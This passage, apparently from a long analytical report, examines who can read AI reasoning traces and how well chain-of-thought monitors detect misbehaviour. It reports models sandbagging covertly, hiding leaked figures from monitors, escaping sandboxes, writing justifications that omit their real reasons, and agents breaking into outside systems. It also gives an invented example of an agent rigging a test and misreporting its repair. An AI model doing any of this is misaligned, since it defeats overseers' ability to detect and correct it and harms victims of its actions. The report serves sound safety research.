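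The restriction was temporary and affected only one evaluator, but it shows how much an evaluator's independence depends on the provider's goodwill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) had made a broader complaint in April. It praised OpenAI and other companies for allowing tests before release, but argued that such tests achieve little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company has no duty to listen to them. A provider that can refuse access can also attach conditions to it, and an evaluator who rejects them may get no traces at all.

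### Embedded evaluators and the EU code

Two developments could make access more dependable. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since announced it is allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

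That phrase leaves open whether the evaluators may read full traces, and from which runs. If they could read only traces from prepared tests, they would have little more than AISI already had. Traces from internal research and real use would be much more valuable, because evaluators could check the provider's claims about its monitoring against runs that its monitors had cleared. Evaluators could also read the text on the provider's premises without taking a copy away, which would address most of the concern about distillation. For the checking to be independent, they would need to choose the runs themselves and be free to publish what they found.

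The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter undertake to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the chains of thought where these are available. This applies to risks that the code classes as systemic, with an exception for models that the company can show are about as safe as one it has already assessed. The code is voluntary, and its standard is an "adequate" number of evaluators with "adequate" access. A company and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether a restriction such as OpenAI's request to AISI leaves access adequate. The code also doesn't require access for ordinary customers, so a provider can comply and still send them encrypted blocks.

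### Deployers and end users

A deployer's own records can look more complete than they are. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a log of each session on the user's computer, including entries labelled as the model's thinking. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, the blogger McCanna describes opening these entries and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The program can display some reasoning on screen, but only as a summary. McCanna understood from Anthropic's documentation that the full text requires an enterprise agreement, and he warns readers to learn this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

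A log of this kind is still useful. McCanna notes that a deployer can record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions. To learn why the agent acted, the deployer would have to ask Anthropic, use an open-weight model from the start, or infer the reason from the order of the actions.

The provider may be able to read the reason but not recognise its importance. Suppose the billing company forbids changes to its software in the last week of the month, but nobody put the rule in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's monitor could read a trace in which the agent plans a change on the 30th and find nothing wrong with it. The company would recognise the violation at once, but it cannot read the plan. Monitoring by the provider is therefore a poor substitute for monitoring by the deployer when it comes to the deployer's own rules. It is a better substitute for detecting conduct that any supervisor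 would condemn, such as stealing passwords.

In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposed narrowing this gap through graduated access. Businesses using AI in critical applications would receive full traces, safety researchers would receive enough data to test their methods, and regulators could audit decisions. The essay acknowledged that this was less open than publishing everything, as DeepSeek does. Anthropic, whose policy the essay rated the most open, has since moved further from the proposal.

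The deployer also decides how much of the reasoning its application shows to end users. For a short time after OpenAI released o1, ChatGPT users saw a summary of the model's reasoning, while developers paid for every reasoning token and received none of it. DeepSeek's visible traces became popular with users, some of whom found them helpful for checking how the model had reached its conclusion. A user who reads the full trace can catch a misread question or a faulty calculation, but is poorly placed to detect a strategy that runs through hundreds of tool calls.

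### Regulators, investigators and accountability

When an agent attacks someone else's computers, the victim usually has records of the attack and the provider has the reasoning. Hugging Face disclosed its breach in July 2026, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. Help Net Security reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Server records can help a government work out which files an agent opened. To check whether the agent's reasoning mentioned going outside its authorised task, the government would need the provider to have kept the trace and to hand it over.

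A regulator depends on the company in the same way, even before any incident has occurred. It can read what a company submits or what the law allows it to demand, but it may be unable to tell whether a selection of traces is representative. Published excerpts have the same limitation. OpenAI revised its Astra card to include examples of the model reasoning about how graders would judge it. These examples make the company's categories easier to understand, but they don't show how common such reasoning is.

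In *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) use the incidents of 2026 to make a legal argument that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce our ability to scrutinise it. Besides the Hugging Face attack, they list a May attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems, which independent researchers uncovered. They also cite Anthropic agents that submitted a false tip to a real police department, and a Google Gemini model that broke out of a third-party testing environment and hacked several companies.

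Their conclusion is persuasive because legal responsibility often depends on knowledge and purpose. A court treats someone who knowingly sends the police a false report differently from someone who makes an honest mistake. Similar questions arise about the company behind a model, even though the model itself is not a defendant. If earlier traces had repeatedly contained plans to leave the test environment, the company had a warning and arguably should have acted. If the model had never written such plans, the company has a better claim that it could not have foreseen the attack. Without the traces, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the company was careless or unlucky.

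The most serious objection is that the law can hold a company responsible without knowing why its agent acted. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous operation pay for the damage it causes, even if the owner was not at fault. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents had broken in and caused a loss. OpenAI would then have a financial reason to prevent attacks by whatever means worked best, and courts would not have to interpret reasoning text that may leave out the model's real reasons.

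This objection holds for compensation after visible damage. It is much weaker for prevention, because a payment does not reveal whether the provider's other agents have the same tendency. It is also weak for sabotaged research, where the victim may never learn that anything happened. A rule that made companies liable regardless of fault could therefore reduce the need for traces in court, but evaluators and incident investigators would need them as much as before.

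The table sets out what each party can ordinarily read when the model is a closed commercial one.

| Reader | Reasoning text available | Terms | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Full traces from training, internal use and public service | The provider's own policies and its contracts with customers | Mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies, in time to stop a run |
| Outside evaluator | Traces from the evaluator's own tests, if the provider agrees | Mostly voluntary agreements, sometimes with limits on how to process the text; signatories to the EU code undertake to give access | How the model reasons in tests; seldom how it reasons in real use |
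| Deployer | A summary, or an encrypted block that it cannot read | The provider's standard terms; possibly more under a special agreement | Unauthorised actions and breaches of its own rules, from its own logs |
| End user | Whatever the application displays, usually a summary or nothing | The choices of the provider and the deployer | Errors in the answer |
| Regulator | Whatever the provider submits or the law compels it to produce | Depends on the jurisdiction | Whether a provider's claims match the evidence submitted |
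| Incident investigator | Full traces, if the provider has kept them and shares them | The provider's consent or a legal order | What happened, from logs; why it happened, mainly with the trace |

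## What the full trace adds, and when it is thin or empty

A monitor that reads the full trace usually catches more misbehaviour than one that sees only the agent's actions. A substitute for the trace, such as a summary, is useful to the extent that it preserves this advantage. The advantage varies between models and tasks, and there is none when a model acts without writing anything first.

In "Monitoring Monitorability", a paper from December 2025, OpenAI researchers measured the advantage of the full trace across many tasks. They introduced a common score and, according to OpenAI's post about the research, 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. OpenAI had published a paper that March on monitoring reasoning models for misbehaviour and the risk of teaching them to obscure it.

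### How OpenAI scores a monitor

In every test, an agent works on a task, and a monitor reads part of the record and answers a question about what the agent did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the truth, which they can establish in several ways.

In an intervention test, researchers change the agent's input, for example by adding a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is C. If the agent then chooses C more often, the hint influenced it, and the monitor should find signs of that influence. A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as one that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor uses the agent's reasoning or actions to predict something that the researchers can verify in the output. On a coding task, for example,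 they may be able to establish that the agent cheated.

OpenAI calls its score g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates: the share of bad runs that the monitor flags and the share of good runs that it leaves alone. The square of the geometric mean of two numbers is their product, so with miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

g-mean² = (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*).

A monitor scores 0 if it flags every run or none, and 0.25 if it flags runs by coin toss. The score does not depend on how rare bad runs are, which makes it convenient for comparing tests but less informative about ordinary use. The monitor in the earlier example, which caught 90% of the bad runs and raised false alarms on 1% of the good ones, would score 0.89, although only about 8% of its alerts were for bad runs.

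Intervention tests need an extra step, because nobody can tell from a single run whether the hint caused the answer. The agent might have chosen C anyway. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, therefore compare many runs with and without the intervention. If *p*₀ is the share of runs that end in C without the hint and *p*₁ the share with it, the total effect of the hint is *p*₁ − *p*₀. As a share of the C answers given with the hint, this is

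*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁.

Suppose the hint raises the share of C answers from 20% to 80%. Then *R* is 0.75, and a good monitor should attribute at least three quarters of the C answers to the hint.

Chance can distort this calculation, even with 30 runs on each side. The original paper kept every problem on which the effect appeared positive, including many where the difference was due to luck. On a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, this made monitorability appear to fall late in one of OpenAI's training runs. Guan and colleagues inspected the answers and found that the model was often not sandbagging, so the monitor was losing points for failing to explain ordinary mistakes. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to compute the score. With this correction, too few problems qualified after about step 600 of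 the training run to give a reliable score.

### How much the reasoning text helps

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, researchers had agents secretly complete a side task during their main work. Access to GPT-5's reasoning increased the monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because the researchers had only summaries of its traces. But monitors also caught it very often without any reasoning text, which left less room for improvement.

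Longer traces are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length can roughly match the ability of a larger model reasoning briefly, and is easier to monitor. A deployer can therefore choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier, in exchange for extra computation and slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model in the comparison only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding.

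Monitors also work better when they are larger, more capable models and when they reason for longer. In tests with OpenAI's o4-mini as the agent, this extra effort improved monitoring faster when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. A deployer without the reasoning text can therefore expect a more expensive monitor to help less than it would help a provider with the full trace.

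OpenAI also tried asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped most when the agent had originally reasoned little. But the monitor gained less from reading the agent's reply alone than from reading both the reply and the new reasoning behind it. If the billing company asks its agent whether it tampered with a test, the company receives only the reply.

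The suite has gaps. Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear. Each evaluation measures only one property, and models may recognise that they are being tested. At the end of 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the two large training runs it examined, but warned that much larger runs might reduce it.

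### Traces that leave out the reason

A long, readable trace can still omit what decided the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 test in which Anthropic gave models hints about exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers without mentioning the hint.

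These percentages may make the traces look worse than they are. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed to mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. This is little help to a monitor that does not know about the hint. If an attacker's web page persuades the billing agent to change an account number, and the agent writes a sensible-looking reason, the monitor has to notice that the reason came from the web page.

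GPT-6 Astra shows the same weakness on two of OpenAI's tests, one on destructive actions and one that adds a patient's opinion to a medical question. The intervention changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave grounds for them that seemed independent of the intervention. Even when OpenAI compared traces of equal length on these tests, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

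### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Most of the difference between Astra and Sol arises because Astra writes shorter reasoning traces. OpenAI ran its evaluation suite on both models and compared what monitors could detect from the reasoning alone, from the actions alone and from the whole record. Astra scored lower than Sol on reasoning alone at most trace lengths. Its traces often leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and they are empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. On several tests the gap largely closed at longer matched lengths, so a deployer may recover some of the lost monitorability by choosing a higher reasoning setting.

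How much a trace reveals also depends on its wording. When a coding task was impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly wrote that it was getting around the restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors and uses more phrases that are unclear, although a reader can generally follow it. Some of these phrases would probably be clear with more context.

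Astra scored higher than Sol when monitors saw only its actions, but a higher score did not always mean that Astra was less intent on hiding things. In one test, both models secretly leaked confidential figures. Sol hid them in places such as acrostics and picture captions, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments. Astra was easier to catch because it hid the figures less skilfully, and OpenAI says it was no less intent on hiding them. There were also real improvements, such as on the medical test, where Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the patient's opinion. When monitors had the whole record, however, Astra generally scored below Sol.

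These tests did not encourage either model to evade its monitor, but OpenAI also ran adversarial tests that did. In one, it instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. When the instructions did not mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. A monitor with the whole record still caught every attack, because the actions were blatant. The runs mentioned earlier, with tool calls and no reasoning text, come from this experiment.

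An operator could look more closely at the actions when a trace is unexpectedly empty. But models also write little when a task is easy, so this would produce many false alarms, and the closer look would help only if the actions themselves were incriminating.

A model's answers alone often don't reveal sandbagging, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's.

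Even with access to the whole record, the first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI actually uses caught almost none of the sandbagging by either model on the multiple-choice test. That monitor checks for misbehaviour in general, so one designed to detect sandbagging might do better. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

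Sabotage leaves more evidence in the actions. OpenAI simulated its own internal services and told the models to carry out tasks such as disabling monitoring while pretending to do ordinary programming. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning. Monitors that could see the actions did significantly better, and Astra almost never evaded a highly sensitive monitor that saw the whole record. Astra evaded the production system more often. That system has to determine which alerts are urgent enough to page the security team, so it can't raise as many false alarms as the highly sensitive monitor.

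OpenAI gave Astra software tasks together with secret mathematics problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to conceal the solutions in its code. Astra solved the problems, but a monitor with the whole record always detected the extra mathematics. OpenAI infers that Astra cannot conceal long reasoning inside text about something else, and that its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This supports the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning.

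### Controllability

Controllability measures how far a model can change the form or content of its trace when instructed to. A model that cannot do this on request probably cannot clean up its trace to deceive a monitor either. A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows that the model can shape its reasoning text but not that it does so uninstructed.

OpenAI measures controllability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or ending each sentence with a given word. For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%.

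The figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking was under 1%, but it comes from traces of about 10,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, these traces were two to three times as long as those in the later comparison. Longer traces are harder for models to control, so the figures do not show whether GPT-5.5 Thinking had more control than GPT-5.4 Thinking. The rise from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Astra can be compared fairly because the later comparison tested all three of its models on the same tasks at the same trace length.

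AISI's own test also shows a large increase. Sol complied with the instruction in 48% of samples and Astra in 93%. These scores differ from those in the other test, which shows how much an absolute figure depends on the instructions chosen and the length of the trace. In AISI's test too, control fell considerably over longer reasoning.

In one of OpenAI's examples of control, it asked the models a trivia question and told them to think about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 Thinking and Sol wrote about the odd instruction and then named the likely answer. Astra described a quiet room with sunlight on a wooden desk, and then answered correctly. Recalling a name takes few steps, so Astra apparently didn't need written reasoning and could fill the trace with something irrelevant. A monitor reading that trace would learn nothing about how the model reached its answer.

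OpenAI does not yet know why controllability rose so sharply. An earlier OpenAI study found that controllability increases with model size and decreases with further post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. But Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text itself, and quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the rise.

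It did find that controllability rose along with the model's ability to work without reasoning text. This correlation does not establish the cause, but a plausible explanation is that a model that can solve a problem without its trace does not have to fill the trace with the solution, so it can write whatever it is instructed to write there.

### Latent reasoning

Astra's developers can at least read whatever it writes. Latent reasoning moves some intermediate steps out of the text, so even a reader with full access cannot see them.

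Each time an ordinary transformer generates a token, the pass through its layers ends in a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token and feeds it back as the next input. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17, and the vector can hold far more, so this step discards most of the information. But the token is the only part of the result that a person can read.

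In one form of latent reasoning, the model skips this step. It takes the vector itself as its next input, and may do so many times before it writes a word. Another form repeats the layers. A looped language model passes its vectors through the same stack of layers several times before it generates each token. If the stack has *L* layers and the model goes through it *T* times, the effective depth is

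*L*ₑ = *L* × *T*.

The larger version of Ouro, an open-weight looped model from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally loops through them four times, for 192 effective layers. Looping adds no parameters, because every pass uses the same ones, but it allows more consecutive steps per token. A 100-layer model that looped four times could take up to 400 steps before writing anything, compared with 100 for the ordinary transformer described earlier.

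Commentators have speculated that Astra is a looped model. OpenAI has said that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but this does not show whether Astra is looped, because the statement is about controllability and not the model's ability to reason without text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, October 2026) examines whether looping makes models harder to monitor.

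The cleanest way to test this is to change only the number of loops in a single model. Ouro was the only open model family that allowed this and could also reason well enough. The researchers ran versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters at four, six and eight loops on 865 questions from eight tasks. In five of the tasks, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. A monitor then checked whether the trace acknowledged this information and used it to reach the answer.

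The score builds on the ratio *R* from the intervention tests. It takes the share of correct answers that the monitor attributes to the added information, divides it by *R*, and caps the result at 100%. If *R* is 0.75 and the monitor makes the attribution for 60% of the answers, the score is 80%. Wang and colleagues also ran versions in which they told the model to conceal the influence of the information. On three of the tasks with a user's guess, the smaller Ouro model then became harder to monitor as the number of loops increased:

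| Task | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores on the other five tasks showed no consistent decline. Across all the tasks and both models, changes in monitorability had no significant correlation with changes in accuracy or text length, so the declines that did occur were not simply due to less accurate answers or shorter text. In some examples, the model used the guess differently. On one logic puzzle, the trace contained 22 passages that referred to the guess with four loops, 6 with six loops and none with eight, although the model ended with essentially the same answer.

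Wang and colleagues ran each question only four times, a small sample given the problems Guan and colleagues found with 30 runs on each side. If a model answers a question correctly half the time and a guess makes no difference, the guess would still appear to help in about 36% of comparisons with four runs on each side. But Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which the guess appeared to help at all three loop settings, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the runs were independent. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one on the logic task.

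A greater uncertainty is that eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and a model designed and trained for eight might use its trace differently.

Wang and colleagues also compared a looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When instructed to conceal, the looped model averaged 78.8%, and the ordinary models averaged between 66.2% and 79.3%. Without that instruction, it scored higher than all of them. The models differ in training data and ability as well as architecture, and Nanbeige has only two loops and 44 effective layers. The result is good evidence that looping does not automatically make a model hard to monitor, but weak evidence about much larger models with many loops. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, which found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable in one setting.

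### Measured trends and predictions

Models can get better at solving tasks without written reasoning even if their architecture stays the same. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that typically take people about three minutes. The task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

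Astra appears to have broken the trend. Before its release, AISI estimated the equivalent time on competition mathematics at 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. At Redwood's rate of doubling, an increase of that size would take about three years. The comparison is rough because AISI and Redwood used different problems, and AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI later estimated 6 minutes for Sol and 40 for Astra, a similar increase.

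Those later estimates come from the December report by Taylor and colleagues, which accompanies AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The report also examines monitoring without access to any reasoning. According to 凤凰网, AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, identified only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

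These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so if that rate also held in the least protected sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result still matters to deployers, who often have only a log of actions, because it shows that newer models can do more without triggering a monitor that reads such a log.

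None of these tests shows how often models evade monitors in ordinary use. AISI measured controllability by giving models explicit instructions, and even recent models struggled to keep following them when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI likewise bases most of its concern about Astra on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also wrote less revealing traces when OpenAI asked it to appear less monitorable, so a model might distort future measurements if it had a reason to.

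Forecasts of how far the decline will go are less certain than the measurements. The December tests match the direction Taylor and colleagues predicted in May, but they cover only a few generations of models.

Pachocki and colleagues measured a link between better text prediction and better unwritten reasoning. They also predict that monitoring will keep getting harder, but this could be wrong if developers learn to train models that write out more of their reasoning, which OpenAI is trying to do.

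AISI thinks monitoring is still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI expects that similar declines in future generations would soon make it much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. The Astra system card does not specify the limit.

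## Summaries, short rationales and self-reports

Most customers can't read the full traces behind these measurements, so they have to rely on four kinds of shorter text instead. These differ in who writes them, when, and from what information, though they may look similar on a screen.

| Text | Writer and timing | What the writer works from | What can go missing | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
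| Reasoning summary | A second model, during or after the reasoning | The full trace | Doubts, abandoned plans, single revealing sentences | The provider, or an evaluator with the full trace |
| Short rationale | The acting model, with its answer or action | The task, the tool results and its own trace | Any influence that the model leaves out | Anyone with the full trace; a deployer can compare factual claims with its logs |
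| Deliberately brief trace | The acting model, before it acts | The task and the tool results | Steps that the model never wrote down | Nobody can compare it with a longer original, because none exists |
| Self-report | The acting model, afterwards, when someone asks | Whatever part of the run is still in its input | Actions that the model denies, misjudges or can no longer see | Anyone with the full trace or the tool-use log |

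### An invented example

Take an invented case in which the billing agent writes four sentences before it edits a file:

> The rounding test still fails for invoices with two tax rates. Every fix I have tried breaks the monthly export. I'll change the expected value in the test so that it passes, and hope nobody checks it against the tax rules. Then I'll run the full test suite and write up the repair.

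A monitor that reads this would flag the third sentence, and the surrounding software could block the edit. A second model might condense the trace to this, also invented:

> The agent investigated a rounding failure on invoices with two tax rates. After several fixes broke the monthly export, it decided to update the test and run the full suite.

This summary contains no false statements and covers the main steps in the right order, but it omits the agent's reason for changing the test and its hope that nobody would notice, which were the only evidence of a problem. Programmers often update tests, usually because the software's correct behaviour has changed, so a monitor that read only the summary would probably let the edit through.

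The agent might then tell its user that it had corrected the rounding and updated the test to match. A manager who read only this rationale would conclude the fault was gone. If the manager asked whether the agent had broken any rules, it might reply that it had only replaced an outdated value in a test. The manager would probably still think the repair was honest, but would at least know which file to open.

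A provider could reduce the loss of information by instructing the summariser to keep every statement about tests, rules and concealment. The summariser would then do much of a monitor's work, and the customer would rely on the provider's judgement of what is suspicious.

### What a summariser keeps

In June 2025 Anthropic told customers that its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of Claude's thinking. For a customer who wants to improve a prompt, the key ideas are the approach and the main steps, but a passing remark that a summary might omit may matter more for monitoring.

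*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) prints a GPT-5.2 trace from a task to write a program that factors 15 using a simulated quantum circuit. During long deliberation about the circuit, the model notes that it could cheat by returning 3 and 5 whatever the circuit produced. It decides to try the calculation and keep those two numbers as a fallback. A reasonable summary of the key ideas could describe the circuit and leave out the brief mention of cheating.

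*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a summariser may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor needs to judge how confident the model was. It also argues that a summariser may add unsupported claims or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The paper's experiments do not test these effects on summaries.

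In June 2025, *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* observed that no tools existed to check how faithful summaries were to the full trace. Direct evidence is still scarce. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* compares summaries with the hidden text for 18 mathematics traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The hidden text was about five times as long as the summaries. In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated its answer before deriving it, and the summaries of 8 of those traces showed this. One summary covered only some closing remarks about formatting.

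The 8 out of 9 result is mildly encouraging because the summariser usually kept a fact that made the reasoning look less impressive. But with only nine cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. A summariser can also preserve the fact that an answer was stated early by keeping the steps in order, whereas it could more easily omit one incriminating sentence among hundreds.

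No published test appears to have measured how much more misconduct a monitor misses when it reads a commercial provider's summaries instead of the full traces. The comparison of GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier suggests that summaries help less than full traces, but it is not conclusive. How much they help may also depend on the reader. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by Algaba and colleagues, which found that summaries and traces varied greatly in how much they helped a reader predict whether an answer was correct. The benefit changed with the reader's ability and with what it could see of the prompt.

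Research on other kinds of summary gives some reason for caution. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), models judged companies from financial documents. A model's judgement changed for 6 to 7% of documents when it reread them, and more than twice as often when it read a summary instead, whichever of four models had written the summary.

A summary can mislead even when it keeps the wording of a warning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies chains of models in which a monitor must decide whether to approve an action that depends on an unverified claim. When the monitors could directly see the warning that the claim was unverified, they approved at most 4% of the risky actions. They approved far more after the text had passed through summarising models. With a better summariser, the warning's wording survived in 98% of cases, up from 59% with a weak one, but the monitors still approved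 42 to 48% of the risky actions. The better summariser often stated the claim as fact in the main clause and moved the warning to the end. The test was small and did not involve reasoning traces, but the billing agent's summary could mislead in the same way if the words "so that it passes" came last.

A provider could measure how much more a monitor misses when it reads summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full traces. It would need to run the same monitor over both versions of the same runs, including some with known misconduct, and publish the two miss rates. Customers can't do this, but they can notice when a summary is missing. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), researchers gave an OpenAI model 22 human rights cases under three sets of instructions. The summaries were empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the instructions, although the model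 generated an average of 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens per case.

### Reasons given with the answer

The acting model writes a short rationale itself, so no second model can lose information, but the acting model also selects what to mention. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how often models' answers omit an influence that appears in their reasoning.

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions paired with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, an answer key for the grader, or an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. Of about 35,000 responses, 10,506 gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words showing that the model had noticed the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

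| Hint appears in the reasoning | Hint appears in the answer | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, so only a reader of the trace would have learned that the hint played a part. These cases are 63% of the 9,222 in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. In another 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it, so even the full trace would not have helped. The answer mentioned a hint that was missing from the reasoning only 48 times, so someone who had the trace would have gained almost nothing by also searching the answer.

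Models differed greatly in how often they mentioned the hint only in their reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases, while Step-3.5-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in over 90%. The results also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, they acknowledged it in both texts 58.8% of the time. When the answer had supposedly come from unauthorised access, they mentioned this only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. A supervisor who can't see the reasoning would therefore often miss the kind of influence they would most want to know about.

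Much of the gap comes from answers that contain no rationale. Young read more than 60 cases closely and found that the models that disclosed the least mostly reasoned at length, followed the hint and then answered with a single letter. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. Single-letter answers omit the reason without giving a false one, and a deployer can see that the explanation is missing. The 55.4% therefore does not measure how often models write misleading rationales, and it might change if a deployer required an explanation with every answer.

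Some models wrote misleading explanations. In a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning supported one option, but the model chose another that a hint had suggested. It then justified that choice to the user with a physiological mechanism that was not in its reasoning. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning included a plan not to say that an option was false, "to avoid confusion". Young treats this as direct evidence of planned suppression, though the plan may only have been meant to keep the answer clear.

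Young suggests that training may be responsible. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model gets no reward for repeating its reasons in the answer. Young did not test this hypothesis.

The figures are approximate because the keyword search misses paraphrases, and some of the keywords, such as "source" and "sequence", can occur without referring to the hint. The reasoning is much longer than the answer, so chance matches probably inflate the difference. About 6.5% of the responses reached a length limit, which may have cut off some answers, but Young estimates that this added at most 3 percentage points. The study covers only cases in which the model followed the hint, and it includes no closed commercial models or agents.

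Closed models can also present their reasoning in a different order from the one they followed. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* includes an example in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a known puzzle about a professor's umbrellas. In the trace, the model begins by recalling an answer and then tries to verify it, but its reply opens with a derivation, as if it had started without an answer.

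### Traces kept short

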